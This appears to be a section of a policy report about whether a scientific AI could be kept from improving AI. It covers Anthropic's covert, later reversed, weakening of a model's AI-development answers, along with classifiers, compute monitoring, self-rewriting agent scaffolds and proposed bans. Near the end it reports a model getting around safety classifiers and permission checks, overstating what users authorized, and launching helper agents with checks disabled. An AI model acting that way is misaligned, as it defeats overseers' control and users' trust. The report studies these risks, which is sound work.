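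Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's scores made a similar jump in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. METR also thinks that other factors played a larger part in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about 2026.

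Anthropic's staff reported merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done. But the increase in code doesn't settle how much faster research goes, because researchers also wait for experiments, and code that a company wouldn't have bothered to write without AI may not be worth much.

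Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's finding as evidence about the software loop. He divides the loop into stages in which better models supply more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate rise in ability brought a large increase in useful labor. The finding changed his view of the second stage only slightly. Progress has roughly doubled without a shortage of compute for experiments, but one could still appear later, and he considers a runaway process far from inevitable.

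The two companies' data suggest that a team using an existing frontier model for science can't assume the model will be of little use for improving AI. But like the benchmark correlations, the data can't show that scientific ability and AI research ability have to go together.

Pachocki's account leaves open the possibility, more hopeful for the materials team, that a model could for a time do frontier mathematics but not yet make fundamental discoveries about training AI. Mathematical breakthroughs began at a loss of about 0.76, but he thought a similar wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and he expected further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in only about five or six months.

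A team would have to know in advance when the period begins and ends, and materials science might fall outside it. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to the chart, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

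## Anthropic's block on frontier AI development in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, trying to sell a model that was strong in science while holding back its help with building AI. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists scientific research among the model's strengths.

Fable 5 is the general-release version of Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted partners could use. Fable 5's safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples of the last category were pretraining pipelines (which prepare text and feed it to a model in training), distributed training infrastructure (which splits a training run across many chips), and AI chip design.

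### The hidden version

When a request touched on one of the other restricted subjects, Fable 5 openly handed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the original system card, since changed, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would still answer requests about AI development, but less effectively and without telling the user.

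Anthropic named several ways to do this. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often new ones, which a company can switch on for only some requests.

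Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, more than 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. They probably send far more than average, so the share was probably smaller, but a company building language models might still have received weakened answers every day.

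For the materials team, the hidden limits are more interesting than the version that replaced them. A refusal leaves a model's ability unchanged, while steering or extra weights can make the running model worse at a subject. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected the limits to have little other effect on the model's behavior. If that was right, a developer can make a frontier model worse at AI development without much effect on its science. But Anthropic dropped the hidden limits before outsiders had much chance to check this expectation.

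Hidden limits would also have made such checks harder, because a poor score on an AI research test could have meant only that Anthropic's software had weakened the answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics worried academic researchers would face this problem.

### The protest and the reversal

The protest began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on models with publicly available weights, objected in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to openly limit the model's help with cybersecurity and biology, and asked why it hadn't done the same for AI research. The secrecy made him suspect the policy was more about protecting Anthropic's lead than about safety.

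Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, also objected mainly to the secrecy. *Behold Mythos!* quotes him as calling it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he thought the policy would help people who argue that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, was more concerned about science, and complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

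In the system card, Anthropic assesses the danger that a misaligned Claude model used at other AI companies might undermine their research. The hidden limit would have produced similar behavior by design. A customer who received suspiciously poor training code would have had no good way to tell whether it came from Anthropic's policy, the AI's own initiative or an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June. A spokesperson apologized and told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". From then on, Fable 5 would visibly pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own apps. Developers using the model through their own software would get a refusal with a reason and could choose to have another model answer instead.

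The visible version had only just started when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because the US government had imposed export controls on it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the controls to a report about the cybersecurity safeguards, not the block on AI development. The model returned on 1 July.

Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. It was probably giving up some precision to be open about the limit. A company can draw a hidden limit tightly because people who want to get past it can't easily tell where it begins, but when the limit is visible, the company has a reason to also block some harmless requests near the boundary.

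Because such requests are rare, even a small error rate would matter. Out of a million requests, the hidden limit would have affected about 300, while a classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

Telling users about the limit didn't satisfy everyone. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction on AI development altogether.

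The redirect also leaves developers with a capable, though weaker, assistant in Opus 4.8. On Anthropic's task of speeding up the training of a small language model, Opus 4.8 achieved nearly half of Mythos 5's average speedup.

### Anthropic's reasons and Howard's objection

Anthropic worried that Claude would help other developers build AI as dangerous as Anthropic's own, perhaps with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but terms mostly restrain people who are willing to obey them. Anthropic blocked the requests to avoid giving the most help to the developers most willing to break the rules.

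The original system card gave another reason, that recent models can accelerate their own development. When Anthropic rewrote the passage, it left this out.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, criticized the policy in a thread quoted by Willison (2026). He argued that a company that wants to slow AI's improvement of AI should stop using its own best model for frontier AI research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic did the opposite, which he said would both advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Howard himself doesn't want a slowdown.

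The frontier could still advance under Howard's rule, though he said that "by definition" it wouldn't. A rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to that rival, so no company could use its lead to extend it. The rule would probably slow progress somewhat and spread power more evenly.

His complaint about Anthropic's own use of the model is harder to answer, because the block did nothing to limit the AI-driven speedup that METR later estimated for the company's research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees with Anthropic's judgment in November that Mythos 5.2 stayed below the company's threshold for automated research. That threshold covers AI that dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams.

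The block makes sense as a way to keep powerful AI away from careless developers, if Anthropic is more careful than they are. It makes much less sense as a way to slow AI development as a whole. A company that only wanted to protect its market might have introduced the same block, so it is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives.

### The biology block on the same model

Anthropic restricted much more of biology than of AI development. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The day after the release, Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the question was sent to the weaker model.

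The classifiers behind both blocks are separate, smaller AI systems that check whether a conversation falls within a restricted subject. For biology, Anthropic writes rules describing what is allowed, creates training examples from them, and trains the classifier on those examples. Anthropic also adds a *safety margin* by setting the classifier to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. At launch, the margin for biology was very wide.

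Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from experts, then retrained the classifier. In August, the company reported that biology redirects had fallen by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 became much more likely to answer questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology courses. It still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that biologists couldn't yet use it for professional research or drug development.

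| | AI development block | Biology block |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | Hidden weakening of about 0.03% of traffic | Visible redirect of almost all biology questions |
| Main change | Visible redirect, from June | About 85% fewer redirects, from August |
| Work Anthropic meant to allow after the change | Most AI development and research | Everyday health and educational questions |
| Work still restricted after the change | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training, AI chip design | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |

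Most of the improvement in biology came from separating everyday questions from research. Separating harmful research from useful research is harder, as Anthropic's examples show. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from studying parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. For professional biologists, Anthropic has turned to checking who the user is.

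The materials team needs a classifier that can tell two kinds of advanced research apart and allow one of them, since one that allows only elementary questions would be of little use. The 85% reduction is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier the team needs is practical, although it does show that a company can correct a very crude one within a couple of months.

The small share of traffic affected by the AI development block does not show that AI research is easier to separate from other work than biology is. Far fewer people build pretraining pipelines than ask about their health, and Anthropic chose to restrict nearly all of biology but only a specialized part of AI development.

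### Where the line falls

The block covers much of the work that scientists seldom need, especially very large training runs. A materials scientist who wants to fine-tune a network that predicts atomic forces should still get Fable 5's full help. A restriction with this scope would therefore limit little of the materials team's research.

Some projects would still be hard to classify. A group training another model on the scale of CellGemma, the language model of gene activity, would need much the same software for splitting up a training run as a commercial language-model developer. An insulator for stacked AI chips could count as materials science or as chip design. A classifier has to decide from the conversation, which may not reveal what the result will be used for.

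Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, has a good example of permitted AI work. Fable 5.1 trained a neural network on an existing map of a fifth of Venus and on radar images, more than thirty years old, from NASA's Magellan mission, then used it to produce a new elevation map of a third of the planet. The new map shows details 2 to 3 kilometers across, compared with 10 to 20 before, and its heights are up to 25% more accurate.

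The same announcement describes how Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, a step towards many drugs. Across 12 targets, nearly half the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. The public version, Fable 5.1, would have sent such a request to an Opus model because the work is professional biology research. The public could therefore use the new model to train a neural network but not for some of its most impressive science, which is roughly the reverse of what the materials team wants.

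The narrow rule also leaves open most of the ways a materials AI could improve itself. It could fine-tune a copy of itself, rewrite its scaffold, or compare training methods on small networks without building a pretraining pipeline or designing a chip. A broader rule could cover this work, but it would also apply to scientists training networks for their simulations. Anthropic avoided this problem because it was worried about people building frontier language models, so it could leave smaller AI projects alone.

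### Later models and other companies

Anthropic seems to have kept the block in some form. In late November 2026, *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for software developers, still listed a refusal category for requests that could help develop competing AI models, and warned that harmless machine-learning work could also trigger it.

It is unclear whether Fable 5.1 has the same block, because the guide doesn't specify which categories apply to which models. The announcement of Fable 5.1 describes changes to the safeguards on biology, cybersecurity and copying, but doesn't mention AI development. It is also unclear whether Fable 5.2, released in November, has the block. The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names only the cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

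By September, the AI development classifier was apparently causing few false alarms. To discourage repeated attempts to get past its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some refused requests, but only in categories where it has measured a low volume of false alarms. AI development is one of those categories.

A low volume of false alarms is less impressive for a classifier that rarely flags anything. If it flagged only three requests in 10,000, there would be few false alarms even if every flag were a mistake. The figure also leaves out the requests the classifier misses, which matter most for preventing AI from improving AI, so it would be zero even for a classifier that never flagged anything and stopped nothing.

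To judge whether the approach could work for science, a team would need a large set of real requests from both science and AI research, including difficult ones such as training a large biological model. Experts would label each request without seeing the classifier's decision. The team could then count how much AI research got through and how much science the classifier blocked. Until somebody publishes such a test, the low number of complaints from scientists is only weak evidence that the approach works.

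OpenAI and Google also have terms that forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models, but it is less clear whether either company enforces them with a classifier for AI development. Understanding AI judged that, even after the reversal, Fable 5's filters as a whole were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

### A limit outside the model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so the visible block removed none of the model's skill at AI research. The block tested whether a company can recognize and refuse certain requests, and provides no evidence that anyone can build a strong scientific AI that lacks skill at AI research. Removing a module like those Roland and colleagues tested would take some of the knowledge out of the weights.

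This matters most if somebody steals the weights, because whoever has them can run the model without Anthropic's classifiers. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biology abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anyone who stole the weights would also get the model's ability to do AI research.

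The block also protects against a different danger from the one the materials team faces. Anthropic aimed it at rival developers and kept the model available for its own AI research. In the team's case, the people running the AI need the protection, but if the team copied Anthropic's arrangement exactly, it would restrict everyone except itself.

If the materials AI started a training run on its own initiative, there would also be no request to refuse. Anthropic's classifiers already check some of the model's output, so a team could have classifiers check the AI's own actions too, but they would then be an obstacle between the AI and its task.

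Models sometimes get around such obstacles. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorized. It also found a few cases in which the model started helper agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. In each case, the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

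That rate of 0.01% is low, but an AI working on a project for six months might produce a million responses, which would include about 100 such cases. Most would probably be harmless. The motive is still a concern, because an AI that trains a stronger model to finish its simulations sooner would also be trying to complete its task.

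## Limits by access and by law instead of by ability

If the materials AI can do AI research, its operators can still withhold the compute it would need to train a stronger model and the access to its own weights it would need to retrain itself. The operators or a government can also forbid the work.

### What a materials cluster could train

The operators can't withhold all compute, because a materials project needs its own cluster. Suppose the team has a thousand GPUs, as many as DeepModeling used to simulate two billion atoms. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, a realistic rate for a modern GPU, the cluster could do about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in six months. That is about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. The AI therefore couldn't train a rival to today's leading models from scratch with current methods, even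 if it took over the entire cluster for the whole project.

Fine-tuning a copy of itself would be much easier. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A tenth of the cluster could do that in 25 minutes.

The choice of hardware could help a little. DFT calculations run well on ordinary processors (CPUs), which are slow at training large neural networks, so a team could give its AI many CPUs and few GPUs. But machine-learned potentials run best on GPUs, so the team would lose much of the speed that makes them useful.

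Otherwise, the operators have to watch what the cluster is doing. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers build tools to detect AI agents that misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorized training runs. The tools could include monitoring, caps on compute for experiments, and a plan for cutting off an agent that behaves suspiciously. They should work even against an AI that is trying to get around them, unless there is strong evidence that it is trustworthy. This precaution is sensible because AI agents from leading companies exceeded their permissions in several incidents in 2026.

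A monitor could easily spot a training run that occupied half the cluster for a month, but a 25-minute run is harder to pick out when the AI is legitimately fine-tuning networks every day. The monitor would have to check what each run is training. This seems feasible, because a network that predicts atomic forces usually has far fewer weights than a language model and learns from atomic positions instead of text.

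### Whether compute limits AI research

A fixed cluster doesn't set a fixed limit on ability, because a better training method gets more out of the same chips. If the AI kept finding such methods, it might eventually train a model on a thousand GPUs that would take a hundred thousand today. Researchers disagree about how far this could go, and the case they usually imagine is a leading AI company with an almost unlimited supply of AI researchers but no new chips.

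The case for compute as a limit is that AI research depends on experiments. Beyond some point, extra researchers would just be waiting for the same chips. Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula that, in a simple form, is

*Y*ʳ = ½*K*ʳ + ½*L*ʳ

where *K* is compute, *L* is research labor and *Y* is the speed of progress, all equal to 1 today. The number *r* measures how well labor can replace compute. If *r* is negative, *L*ʳ shrinks towards zero as labor grows, so with *K* fixed at 1, *Y*ʳ can't fall below ½. When *r* is −0.2, the top speed is 2⁵, or 32 times today's. When *r* is −0.4, it is less than 6 times.

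*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, says that estimates of *r* from the wider economy imply top speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's. Forethought expects compute to matter less in AI research. The economic estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changes only about twofold, and they don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Skeptics reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs. But the world can run fewer of these than it could ten years ago, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of compute, and progress hasn't slowed down.

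*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used the choices four AI companies made between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well labor replaces compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. For every 1% that salaries rose relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%, which suggests that companies can readily swap one for the other. But training runs were also growing, so each experiment near the size of the largest model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

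The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what one counts. The data are also weak, because there are 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute at every company. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the whole debate rests on weaker evidence than most people realize.

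Limited compute could also slow progress by keeping training runs small. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites evidence that some of the biggest improvements in training methods help mainly in large runs. In one comparison, a modern network design needed 6 times less compute than an older design in a small run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. An AI with a small cluster might therefore invent a better method and get little of the benefit. But even the larger of these runs was tiny, and improvements that come from better training data may not depend on size in the same way.

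The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that automated AI research would produce a hundred-thousandfold gain in effective compute within a year without more hardware. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article and expects compute to be a strong limit, puts the chance of a gain that large in a year at about 15%.

Two economic models from late 2026 use more recent data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. In their rough calibration, this happens if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude models gained about 16 points after early 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup from using them, which is about 9%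 per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but that the benefit per point is growing.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI both takes over a growing share of research tasks and does each task with less and less compute. Efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Its estimated return is 1.07, and anything above 1 is enough, but the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so 49% may be too high.

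Even if progress can't keep accelerating on fixed compute, steady progress could still carry the AI past the level at which the materials team tested it. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability already falls about tenfold a year, though he thinks it could be anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold. An AI on a small cluster would probably progress more slowly, since leading companies use far more compute for experiments. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed.

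Cunningham and colleagues also think AI progress is more likely to speed up on tasks a computer can check, such as optimizing AI software, than on work that is harder to check. This is nearly the opposite of what the team wants.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

An AI's access to its own weights is easier to withhold than compute. The operators can keep the weights on a separate server that takes in text and returns text, which is how most customers already use commercial models. The AI then can't fine-tune a copy of itself, although it could still fine-tune another language model if it could download one. Designing materials doesn't require access to the weights, so this limit hardly hinders the science.

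Limits on access depend on good security. Clymer and colleagues recommend that, before AI can rapidly improve itself to a catastrophic level, developers be able to stop both well-funded attackers and the AI itself from copying the model's weights to outside systems.

An AI with no access to its weights can still improve its scaffold, the code around the model. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) tested how much an agent can gain this way in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. Their agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed, but it could edit its whole scaffold. After each round, a program scored the new version for accuracy, speed and running cost. The best version so far then studied the results and wrote the next one.

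Over 15 rounds, the agent's accuracy on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The run cost about $7,000. Some improvements were ordinary programming tools. At first, the agent could change a file only by rewriting all of it, so it wrote an editor that could change individual parts. Later, it added a tool for finding where a program defines a name.

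The score rose unevenly and was only 27% in the round before the peak. With 50 tasks and one run, some of the gain could be luck. In a separate experiment on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the agent gained little. One of its models was already good at these without help, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the agent's added reasoning steps hindered it.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent can also get better at improving itself. One part of their program does the task, and another rewrites the whole program, including itself. The language model's weights again stayed fixed. The program practiced on two jobs: predicting whether a conference would accept an AI paper, and writing the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Across five runs of 100 rounds, the median score on new tasks rose from 0 to 71%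 for papers and from 0.060 to 0.372 for the robot. Part of the gain on papers was trivial, since the original program scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format.

The researchers then gave the practiced programs a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The programs scored zero at first, but within 50 rounds they typically produced a grader that was right 63% of the time. Programs without the practice typically still scored zero. To find out what had carried over, Zhang and colleagues moved one part at a time. Moving only the part that does the rewriting led to a score of 62%, while moving only the part that does the task led to 10%.

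This is fairly direct evidence that skill at self-improvement can carry over from one field to another. The skill included habits such as keeping notes on what had worked and tracking scores from round to round. A materials AI could pick up the same habits while improving its scaffold for chemistry, then use them to get better at AI research.

But the head start mostly disappeared with more time. When the programs rewrote themselves for 200 rounds, the practiced ones reached 64% and the others 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown self-improvement that speeds up or continues without limit.

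Gains also seem to be much smaller when the starting point is good. Zhang's group gave the program a mathematics grader that other researchers had built, and the program raised the grader's accuracy on the full test from 56.1% to 60.1%. The much larger gains in both projects came partly from fixing obvious shortcomings, such as a clumsy way of editing files or answers in the wrong format. An AI that starts with a good scaffold probably has less to gain, though a few points could still matter if it was already close to being useful for AI research.

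The operators could prevent most of this by making the scaffold read-only and starting every task from a clean copy. That would also take away useful tools such as MatClaw's file of lessons from failed runs. A reasonable compromise would be to let the AI keep notes but require a person to approve changes to its code. Even then, the AI could build an aid outside itself, like the calculator in Yudkowsky's example. For instance, it could write a simulation program that also calls another language model.

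### How proposed rules define what they forbid

Rules could stop the AI's operators as well as the AI, but somebody has to define the forbidden work. Clymer and colleagues start from a red line that an international group of scientists proposed in 2024: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Taken literally, this covers a materials AI that retrains a network to predict atomic forces better. The science could continue if a person approved it, but Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, so a careless approval might satisfy the wording.

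A bill in the US Congress would instead ban AI systems based on what they can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would also pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also includes any AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

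The wording about modification matters most to the materials team because it covers an AI that lacks a skill but could acquire it. An AI that knew nothing about AI research but could learn it from a textbook might still be banned if it was already superhuman in enough other fields. AlphaFold would presumably be legal because it only predicts structures, but an AI that could invent nanotechnology might not be, since that work spans physics, chemistry and engineering. The summary lists no exemption for scientific AI, and the pause could prevent a team from building such a system until a new federal regulator had set its rules.

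Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. If so, the ban could also cover general models that scientists use now. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This is closer to what the materials team wants, because it could still allow AI to do chemistry. Much would depend on whether the ban counted an AI that trains better simulators as an AI that builds better AI.

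In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The delay would apply only to that use, so scientists could use the model for chemistry from the first day. In a six-month project, the delay would leave time for at most two or three steps in which one model helps build the next. That could be a useful limit for the materials team, but it wouldn't stop an AI from making one large improvement after the wait.

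MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence", relies heavily on compute limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². UMA took around 10²² operations to train, which is close to the lower threshold, so chemists could keep building networks of that kind. But GPT-4 took about 20 times the upper limit, so a team couldn't legally train a general scientific AI on that scale. Because better methods would let developers do more within the limit, the draft also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer. That restriction might cover a materials team that discovered a much better way to train its simulators.

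| Proposal | What it restricts | Narrow materials tool | General materials AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 red line | AI improving AI without human approval and assistance | Allowed | Allowed, but needs approval to train networks |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI with broad human-level ability, or easily modified to have it | Probably allowed | Probably banned |
| Casar's narrower ban | Recursive self-improvement | Probably allowed | Depends on the wording |
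| Amodei's wait | Early use of a much stronger model to build the next one | Allowed | Allowed |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some AI research | Allowed, with monitoring of larger runs | Banned if its training exceeds the limit |

Anthropic's risk threshold for automated research applies to fields where rapid progress could be dangerous, and it groups AI with energy, robotics and weapons research. A materials AI that did ten years of work on batteries or explosives in six months might cross this threshold even if it had no skill at AI research. A system powerful enough for a pivotal act would be especially likely to cross it, because its purpose is to give its operators a decisive advantage.
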